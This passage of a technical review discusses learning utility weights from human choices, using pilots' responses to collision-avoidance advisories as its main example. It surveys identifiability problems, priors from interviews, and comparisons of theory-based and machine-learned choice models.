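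In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) recorded ten pairs of people for 409 minutes as they drove powered chairs along office corridors while talking. Most terms in the utility function penalise deviation from a preferred value, such as a separation of about 1.4 metres. To find the weights, Morales and Ferreri took 900 moments from the recordings and compared what each driver did in the next three seconds with the alternatives their planning software generated.

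| Weights | Average log-likelihood | Typical probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | −4.774 | 0.8% |
| Equal | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| Fitted | −3.346 | 3.5% |

Equal weights account for about 70% of the improvement over chance, so most of it came from choosing sensible terms and scales. The fitted weights did almost as well on pairs of drivers left out of the fitting, with an average of −3.360.

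The weights in the final software range from 0.53 for the angle between the two chairs to 6.00 for position across the lane, but not all of them are estimates. Morales and Ferreri changed several after the fitting, because a method that ranks options at single moments misses problems that build up over a journey, such as the chairs swapping sides. They also noticed that a limit on the vehicles could be mistaken for a preference. The drivers' median speeds suggested a preferred speed of 1.09 metres per second, but the chairs could not exceed 1.24, and many drivers were at that limit. Similarly, a modeller who ignores how fast an aircraft can climb might mistake that limit for reluctance to leave the present course.

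### Strong preferences or consistent choices

λ and the weights appear in the logit likelihood only as products. In the simulator example, w1 = 3.9 and w2 = 0.125 fit both a pilot with α1 = 31, α2 = 1 and λ = 0.125 and a pilot with weights ten times as large and λ = 0.0125. The second pilot cares more about both terms but chooses less consistently for a given difference in utility, so choices alone can't distinguish the two. The usual solution is to fix one weight, such as α2 = 1, and interpret the others as trade-off rates.

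The choice of scale doesn't affect predictions as long as the pilot stays equally consistent, but it matters when a modeller compares people or conditions. If w1 and w2 both double after an airline installs a better display, the pilots may just be making fewer mistakes, whereas if only w1 doubles, their trade-off rate has changed. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) learned weights for drivers at junctions without traffic lights and found its model more sensitive to the ratios between weights than to their absolute size.

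Pooling choices from several people can also make them look inconsistent. Suppose that one pilot always accepts a change of up to 20 feet per second to double the separation and another always accepts up to 30. At 25 feet per second, half of their combined choices are to change course, so a shared model treats two consistent pilots as one erratic pilot. Fitting separate weights for each person solves this if there are enough choices from each. Otherwise, the shared weights amount to a compromise between people, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares to a hidden social welfare function.

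The other problem is a wrong list of options. Learning from observed choices requires the researcher to know the full set of options, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) names as a limitation. Lee and Wolpert's pilot always takes the best of five random vertical speeds. A modeller who assumed that this pilot had considered every possible speed would attribute the scatter in the pilot's choices to a low λ. An experimenter can avoid the problem by offering a short, fixed set of manoeuvres.

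### Different rewards, same behaviour

When a person takes a sequence of actions, even perfect knowledge of their behaviour does not determine the reward. Suppose there are 10 states with three actions each. The action probabilities give 20 independent numbers, because the three in each state add up to 1, but the reward has 30 unknown values. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme case for a person who always chooses optimally. If every action has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so this reward fits whatever the person did.

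Rawat and Rust mention another reward that always fits, r(s, a) = log π(a|s), which is higher for actions that pilots choose more often. If V is zero in every state, this reward satisfies the equations in step 2 and returns exactly the observed probabilities, whatever the transition probabilities are. A modeller who used it would therefore predict that pilots respond to any new aircraft or alarm system just as they did to the old one, while the true reward would usually lead to a different prediction.

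Researchers have several ways to narrow down the possibilities:

- They can assume a formula with few weights, as in the pilot formula. This often settles the matter, but the answer is then only as good as the formula.
- They can assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, which Rawat and Rust describe, that action was to stop reading, with a reward of zero. If the assumption is wrong, the model may still fit perfectly and mispredict what happens when conditions change.
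- They can observe the same people in different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two sufficiently different environments reveal the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that no further observation of behaviour can remove that constant.
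- They can prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that fit and narrows them down by assuming a simple structure, for example that most values are zero.

For pilots, a second environment could be a simulator session in an aircraft that climbs half as fast. But the modeller may not need a unique reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who only wants the best course of action can use any reward that leads to it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) similarly notes that a researcher can estimate other quantities if they are the same for every reward that fits.

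### Attributes that move together

The pilot formula has a problem of this kind that more data of the usual sort would not solve. For any vertical speed a between the present speed ż and the RA's speed T, the two penalties add up to exactly the lower limit derived earlier, α3|T − ż| + (α2 − α3)|ż − a|. The first term is the same for every such speed, so it cancels when the pilot compares them. If all the recorded pilots chose speeds in this range, a modeller could estimate α2 − α3 but neither weight separately. The values α2 = 1 and α3 = 0.5 would fit exactly as well as α2 = 2 and α3 = 1.5. Yet for a pilot in level flight with an RA to climb, each foot per second of descent adds 1.5 points to the total penalty with the first pair and 3.5 with the second.

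To separate the weights, the modeller needs choices in which pilots went beyond the RA or against it, or choices they made before any RA sounded. A stated value of α3/α2 from the interview question about climbs and descents would also work, if the modeller trusts it.

Separation and obedience also tend to rise together, because TCAS normally advises the direction that gives more room. An experimenter can break the link by including some RAs that don't improve separation. In other cases, the features overlap by definition. Morales and Ferreri gave a weight of zero to how far one chair is ahead of the other, because the distance and angle between the two chairs already determine it. *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) aims to recover the cost function of people flying quadcopters, which requires a method that can handle several independent solutions.

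### Beliefs that look like preferences

Most studies avoid having to separate a person's beliefs from their concerns by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Rawat and Rust warn that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, implicitly make the same assumption.

Both driving studies evaluate a driver's options using the movements of other road users. Morales and Ferreri scored each option against what the partner actually did next, so that errors in a prediction model wouldn't distort the weights. This treats the drivers as if they had foreseen their partner's movements perfectly. Huang and colleagues mostly let the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths. When they replaced those recordings with forecasts in the test, the error with personal weights rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres.

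If the researcher already knows the reward, they can estimate the beliefs instead. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and the researchers inferred what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve. They attributed the servers' mistakes to distorted beliefs. Pilots have no such simple reward, because they also care about their course. An experimenter could pause the simulator, ask how likely the pilot thinks a real threat is, and use the answer in the model instead of an assumed probability.

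### Too few near-collisions

Drivers on a highway almost never choose to crash, which makes the penalty for crashing hard to estimate. If some of the available options end in a collision and nobody picks them, a larger penalty always makes the observed choices more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Huang and colleagues set the collision weight, the most safety-critical number in their learned reward, to −10 by hand and found that this gave better accuracy than learning it.

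The offset δ raises the same difficulty. Refitting the 60 simulator choices gives a log-likelihood of −39.1 with an offset of 1 foot and −39.2 with an offset of 100 feet, so both fit almost equally well. But the model with the 1-foot offset implies that the pilot would change vertical speed by up to 69 feet per second to increase the separation from 10 feet to 100, while the model with the 100-foot offset implies a limit of 22. More encounters at 300 feet and above would help little in choosing between them. The modeller needs either choices at much shorter distances, which only a simulator can safely provide, or another basis for setting δ, such as the size of the aircraft.

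### Stated weights as a prior

When there are few choices to learn from, the modeller can combine them with what pilots said by using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the likelihood by a prior. The prior expresses how plausible each set of weights was before the modeller saw any choices. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced this use of Bayes' rule to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) uses the rule to update an estimate of a user's weights after every choice.

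Many modellers use a prior without calling it one. Both driving studies subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. A person whose weights are all zero would choose at random, which few modellers believe drivers or pilots do. Centring the prior on stated weights is usually more plausible and changes the calculation only slightly.

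The prior should apply to trade-off rates such as α1/α2, because interviews give no estimate of λ. The invented interview answers put α1/α2 between 18 and 36 feet per second, depending on the method, so a modeller might use a normal distribution with mean 27 and standard deviation 6. The 60 choices gave an estimate of 31 with a standard error of 2.5. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives about 30.5, so the interviews barely change the result. With only six such choices, the standard error would be about 8 and the combined estimate about 28.5, which is closer to the interview estimate than to the one from choices.

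Combining interviews with choices can't correct a bias they share, and a modeller who looks only at the combined estimate won't see whether the two disagree. The example has no choices below 300 feet, so that part of the curve would come almost entirely from what pilots said. A modeller should compare the two estimates before combining them, and widen the prior if the interview method is known to distort weights.

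Alternatively, the modeller can treat stated comparisons as extra data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* sets out one likelihood for stated preferences and another for observed choices. Adding the two log-likelihoods gives a single function to maximise. Giving each source its own λ would be sensible, since a pilot may answer a questionnaire more consistently than they react to an alarm.

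*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses stated choices for a different purpose, to control for hidden differences between people. Suppose pilots who volunteer for extra TCAS training comply more often. They may have been more obedient to begin with. If researchers ask all the pilots what they would do in the same imaginary encounters, they can compare trained and untrained pilots who gave the same answers. The answers don't have to predict behaviour accurately, as long as they capture the hidden differences that would otherwise distort the comparison.

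This works best when the answers and the actions come from the same people. When they come from separate datasets, Méango and colleagues can only calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect. They demonstrate the method on retirement decisions in an American survey. The survey and radar evidence on TCAS also comes from separate datasets.

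## Hand-crafted and learned models compared

A utility function written from interviews and one fitted to choices may contain the same terms. They differ in how well they predict familiar choices, how well they work in new conditions, and whether their trade-offs are sensible in cases nobody has checked. Most of the evidence comes from lotteries, games and driving rather than from pilots.

### Prediction in familiar conditions

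An early comparison came from security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets at random and an attacker who knows each target's chance of being guarded picks one to attack. If x is that chance, R the attacker's reward for success and P the negative payoff for being caught, the expected utility of attacking is (1 − x)R + xP. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), replaced this formula with a weighted sum, w1x + w2R + w3P, put it into the logit rule and fitted the weights to people's choices of target.

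The main alternative was MATCH, an algorithm that limits the defender's losses without a detailed model of the attacker. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, defences based on the learned weights did better than MATCH. The weighted sum is wrong as a theory of gambles, because a guard should matter more when the penalty for being caught is larger, but it was still good enough for planning defences.

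Contests on risky choice give more exact scores. The organisers publish people's choices between pairs of lotteries, teams build models, and the organisers test the models on new lotteries. The 2015 contest used laboratory data from 446 people and 150 problems. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) beat every machine learning method that did not use theory. The winner was a small extension of BEAST with no machine learning.

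BEAST, which has no utility curve, assumes that people compare the options' expected values, add an adjustment based on a few outcomes they imagine, and make some random errors. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) describes four ways of imagining an outcome. People may draw it with its stated probability, treat all the outcomes as equally likely, expect the worst, or consider only whether it is a gain or a loss.

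Suppose someone can choose between €3 for certain and an 80% chance of €4. The gamble has the higher expected value, €3.20. But someone who treats its two outcomes as equally likely values it at €2, someone who expects the worst values it at nothing, and someone who only wants a gain prefers the certain €3. BEAST can therefore explain why many people take the €3. Lee and Wolpert's pilot also chooses from a small mental sample, judging each move by ten imagined situations.

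*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a second contest, held in 2018. Teams could learn from 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. The organisers expressed accuracy as a number of people, so a score of 20 means that a researcher would have to observe about 20 people facing a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

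| Entry | Rank out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning combined with BEAST | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only entry without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The difference between the top two entries was not statistically significant, but the entry without theory was significantly worse than the winner. With this amount of data, machine learning added little to BEAST, and leaving out theory made predictions worse.

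The theory a team used also mattered. On problems where people got no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 on its own, while the best version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, scored 7.2. The priority heuristic, another well-known theory, scored 0.6, which means that a single person's choice would have been a better predictor.

In a different comparison in 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia tested 58 models on 19 datasets, and a version of prospect theory came first. They excluded models that need simulation to make predictions, including BEAST. When Agassi and Plonsky added BEAST, prospect theory still did best on problems designed by hand. But BEAST did as well or better when the problems were chosen at random and the models had to predict the choices of people they had no data on.

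Similarly, a model of pilots that does well on dramatic encounters picked by an expert may do badly on a random sample from radar data. Modellers should therefore test it on the kind of encounter it is meant to predict.

Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, think peer review has helped keep prospect theory dominant, because reviewers tend to favour papers that share their assumptions. They suggest that journals accept some papers on condition that the authors organise a prediction contest. Erev helped develop BEAST and run both contests, so he has a stake in the argument. But the contests were open to anyone, and the organisers scored every entry by its error on data the teams had not seen.

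Theory remains useful even when more data is available. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the winning combination from 2018, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data.

### Adding learned corrections to a theory

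The 2018 winner's inputs included BEAST's prediction for each problem and 13 quantities based on the mechanisms inside BEAST. An algorithm learned how to combine them. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either kind of input, the predictions got worse.

In an older medical study, Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to examine biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, name the features they considered important and predict how long each patient would survive. A statistical formula that combined the features predicted survival far more accurately than the pathologists did. This suggests taking the pilot formula's attributes from interviews and its weights from data.

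A theory can be a useful input to a learning algorithm even if its predictions are badly wrong. Plonsky and colleagues point out that the kind of algorithm they used would learn just as much from BEAST's predictions if they were reversed, with 30% in place of 70%. The predictions only need to differ between problems in which people behave differently.

Lee and Wolpert's uncalibrated model might therefore help to predict compliance with RAs. Suppose it predicts 80% compliance in encounters where the true figure is 50%, and 60% where the true figure is 20%. An algorithm trained on radar records could correct both predictions. It could also use the formula's three terms as separate inputs, along with facts the formula leaves out, such as whether the aircraft is on a parallel approach. But the benefit has limits, since adding machine learning to the priority heuristic raised its score from 0.6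 to only 3.7.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, used machine learning to find out what a theory was missing. They recorded 93,460 choices by 4,900 people in 2,416 games. In each game, two players had two options each, and the payoffs depended on both players' choices. They then trained a neural network on the choices. The table shows each model's accuracy on a scale from random guessing (0%) to the network's accuracy (100%).

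| Model | Progress |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds perfectly to the other | 24% |
| Level-1 thinking with random errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 thinking, with the amount of error depending on the game | 96% |
| Level of thinking and amount of error both depending on the game | 97% |

The players in the 82% model, like the model pilot, reason to a limited level and choose imperfectly. Using a neural network to estimate a separate λ for each game closed most of the remaining gap, since the model could then account for people choosing less consistently in harder games.

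Zhu and colleagues then built a difficulty index from features of the games, such as how many steps of reasoning they require. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain of their choices when a game scored higher on the index, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

In Lee and Wolpert's model, the pilot considers five moves and ten situations in every encounter, though some encounters are presumably harder for pilots than others. A modeller with enough data could let these numbers vary with the encounter and keep the weights fixed. Otherwise, the fitted weights may reflect differences in difficulty as well as pilots' preferences.

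Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, stay even closer to the theory. They rewrote BEAST as a differentiable function, so that a computer can fit its parameters to large datasets in small steps, as it fits the weights of a neural network. The parameters keep their psychological meaning.

### Carrying a model over to new conditions

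A model that predicts one group of people well may rely on habits that another group doesn't share. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tested models of how people value lotteries on groups other than the ones the models were fitted to. Models based on economic theory predicted more reliably than black-box machine learning.

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues tested how well models transferred between the laboratory data from the 2015 contest and an online dataset of more than 13,000 problems. The table gives the root mean square error in the predicted share of choices, in percentage points, for problems the models had not been trained on.

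| Model | Training data | Error in the laboratory | Error online |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 10 | 16 |
| Random forest with psychological inputs | Laboratory | 10 | 13 |
| Neural network | Laboratory | 7 | 17 |
| Neural network with added noise | Laboratory | 12 | 12 |
| Random forest with psychological inputs | Online | 12 | 10 |
| Neural network | Online | 14 | 11 |

The laboratory-trained neural network was the most accurate model on laboratory data and the least accurate on online data. The laboratory dataset was too small to train the network, so the researchers first trained it on artificial choices generated by BEAST, a theory-based model, and then adjusted it to the real choices. BEAST also lost accuracy online, so basing a model on theory doesn't guarantee that it will transfer.

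The two groups seem to have differed mainly in consistency. Even when one lottery was clearly better, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split. Thomas and colleagues modelled this by assuming that some online participants were guessing and that the rest chose like the laboratory participants, but with more noise. This explained over half of the difference between the datasets and cut the laboratory network's error on the online data from 17 points to 12.

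In terms of the logit rule, λ had changed more than the preferences had. A modeller moving a pilot model from the simulator to the cockpit could likewise keep the trade-off rates and re-estimate λ from a fairly small number of real encounters. That would fail if the trade-offs also change, for instance because pilots care less about separation in a simulator, where they know nobody can be hurt.

BEAST-GB did better at this kind of transfer. Plonsky and colleagues report that it also predicted choices in experimental settings outside its training data, more accurately than direct extrapolation from choices observed in other settings.

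### Predicting responses to a new kind of advisory

Londner and Moss's table of compliance probabilities covers only instructions to climb and descend, so engineers could not use it to predict how pilots would respond to a proposed system that can tell them to turn left. They could use a utility function, as long as they can describe the new options in terms of the function's attributes.

Lee and Wolpert used their model in this way to test an imagined version of TCAS that could advise turns, which the real system doesn't measure horizontal positions well enough to do. The first aircraft to receive an RA was always told to keep its heading. For the second, the system simulated the rest of the encounter under each of five instructions (turn hard left, turn moderately left, keep the heading, turn moderately right or turn hard right) and issued the one with the highest average separation. Compared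 with telling both pilots to keep their heading, this increased the average separation and shifted the whole distribution upwards.

Some of the improvement is built into the method, because keeping the heading is one of the five instructions and the system chooses between them by simulating the same model pilots who then fly the encounter. Apart from sampling error, it can't do worse than a system that always gives the same instruction. The size of the improvement is more informative, but it depends on how willing pilots are to turn. The published utility function penalises only changes of vertical speed, so the modeller has to add a penalty for turning and can't estimate its weight from records of vertical RAs.

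A critic could argue that a prediction from an uncalibrated model is no better than no prediction, and may be worse if it gives engineers false confidence. Lee and Wolpert claim only that the exercise demonstrates how to evaluate a new technology. They also point out that experiments with real pilots in simulators are expensive and produce few data points.

Even a small experiment could help settle the argument. A modeller could fit the weights to pilots' responses to vertical RAs, use manoeuvres made before any RA to estimate the penalty for turning, and then predict what pilots in a simulator will do when told to turn. If the predictions were wrong, the utility function would lose its main advantage over the table.

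### Checking the implied trade-offs

A utility function that predicts common choices well can still imply absurd trade-offs in rare ones. One way to find these trade-offs is to calculate which pairs of outcomes the function scores equally and consider whether any sensible person would be indifferent between them.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues applied this kind of check to rewards that researchers had used to train self-driving cars. They calculated how often a car could crash before the reward for driving fell below the reward for staying parked. Even the most cautious reward they could test this way still favoured driving when the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do.

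The pilot formula does badly on a similar check. With the invented weights from earlier and an offset of 1 foot, the modelled pilot accepts a collision risk of up to about 7% to avoid a routine climb. This is hard to reconcile with the interviewed pilots' claim that they would do whatever is necessary to avoid a collision.

Increasing α1 solves this problem but creates another. For the pilot to climb when the chance of a collision is one in a million, α1 must satisfy

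α1 × log 501 / 1,000,000 = 12.5

which makes it about 2 million. The same pilot would then follow the RA to increase a harmless separation of 2,000 feet by 0.15 inches. No single value of α1 gives sensible answers in both cases. A modeller could instead add a fixed penalty for a collision, which would separate the fear of hitting the other aircraft from the wish for more room.

A predictive function may fail such a check and still be right, because people sometimes take foolish risks. But the evidence for a foolish trade-off should come from people's behaviour, and here the trade-off comes from a curve and an offset that the modeller chose for convenience.

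Designers often set weights by trial and error. Booth and colleagues studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), in which experts designed rewards for a simulated creature that has to eat but can do so only when it isn't thirsty. The experts tended to rate each situation separately, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time. For example, the creature might get 1 point for each step when it is fed and 0.5 for each step when it is hungry but not thirsty. If food and water are far apart, it may collect more points by staying beside the water and never eating. Booth and colleagues also found that some rewards worked well only with the algorithm the expert had tested them on.

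Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, used an automatic search instead of trial and error to set the penalties in a reward function. They were designing a system that advises aircraft, including on turns, rather than modelling a pilot. The reward function penalises near-collisions, issuing an alert, reversing an instruction and ending an alert. An earlier version of the system had performed worse than existing methods, partly because nobody had tuned the penalties properly.

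Cone and colleagues fixed the near-collision penalty at −1 and let a program search for the other three penalties between −1 and 0. The program trained a new system for each set of penalties and scored it on how often near-collisions, alerts and reversals happened in simulated encounters. These penalties are hard to set by intuition because they add up. If the alert penalty is −0.01 per step and an alert lasts 20 steps, the total is −0.2, so the system should issue the alert only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than 20 percentage points.

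This approach works for designers because they know what outcomes they want. Someone modelling pilots has no such target and would have to search for the weights that best reproduce what pilots do, which is the same as learning the weights from pilots' choices.

### Later pilot models

The models that grew out of Lee and Wolpert's work can handle far more traffic, but their designers still choose the weights. *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* simulates 180 or more piloted aircraft sharing the sky with uncrewed ones. It explains that the weights are set by hand because uncrewed aircraft don't yet have routine access to this airspace, so there is no data on how pilots respond to them. Once there is data, modellers can adjust the weights and add or remove terms until the model fits. Two years later, Albaba and Yildiz also say there is too little data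 and that simulation is the only way to predict what will happen.

This is a good reason for guessing how pilots will treat uncrewed aircraft, but a weaker one for guessing how much they care about separation or staying on course. Radar had recorded tens of thousands of responses to TCAS by then, and those records could at least have narrowed the range of plausible weights. Albaba and Yildiz cite a finding that only 13% of pilots' reactions matched the behaviour TCAS's designers had assumed.

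The 2017 study compared its model with five encounters from an earlier model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from radar data. It used these five because the pilots in them avoided each other without changing altitude or speed, and the study's own simulated pilots could only fly straight or turn 45 degrees. The aircraft followed similar paths in both models. In one encounter, the closest approach came after 42 seconds instead of 40, and the distance between the aircraft at that point differed by about 0.05 nautical miles, or 300 feet. Both models started the aircraft with the same positions, speeds and headings, so the paths would have been similar under many different weights.

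The weights made a large difference in crowded airspace. When the researchers increased the weights on safety relative to progress and effort, pilots at first broke the separation rules less often. Beyond a certain point they broke them more often, because they swerved so far off course that they got in the way of other aircraft. In simulations with only two aircraft, violations kept falling. A modeller who is unsure about the weights therefore can't assume that a high weight on safety is the cautious choice.

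The model's levels of reasoning are also borrowed, with 10% of pilots assigned to level 0, 60% to level 1 and 30% to level 2 based on experiments that may not have included any pilots. Models of road traffic are easier to check, and Albaba and Yildiz mention a later version of the method for highway drivers that they and others compared with real traffic data.

### Simulating people from interviews

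A language model can use an interview without anyone writing down weights. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model one transcript at a time and had it answer questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. In economic games, where people made decisions about money, the corresponding measure was a correlation of 0.66.

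A 2025 test by Peng, Toubia and colleagues was less encouraging. They simulated people using long surveys instead of interviews, and compared each simulation with the real person in 19 new studies. The simulations were about 75% accurate, but their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones. Both figures can be true because a simulation that always gives typical answers will be close to most people's answers without capturing how people differ.

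Other researchers train language models on people's choices. Centaur, based on Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained on more than 10 million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, according to heise online's *Study*. A modeller can't read trade-off rates from such a model, but could give it a long series of choices and fit weights to its answers.

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) includes a method that keeps the weights visible. A language model extracts features based on BEAST from a lottery described in words, and a regression then estimates each feature's weight. A similar method might work for pilots' incident reports. A language model could record whether the crew had seen the other aircraft, which radar doesn't show, and the modeller could add this to the data used to estimate the weights.

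A simulated pilot based on an interview could also answer questions the interviewer never asked, such as how large a turn the pilot would accept to double the separation. The answer would still depend on what the real pilot said about themselves. If pilots say they follow RAs when uncertain, the simulated pilots will probably do so too, whether or not the real ones do.
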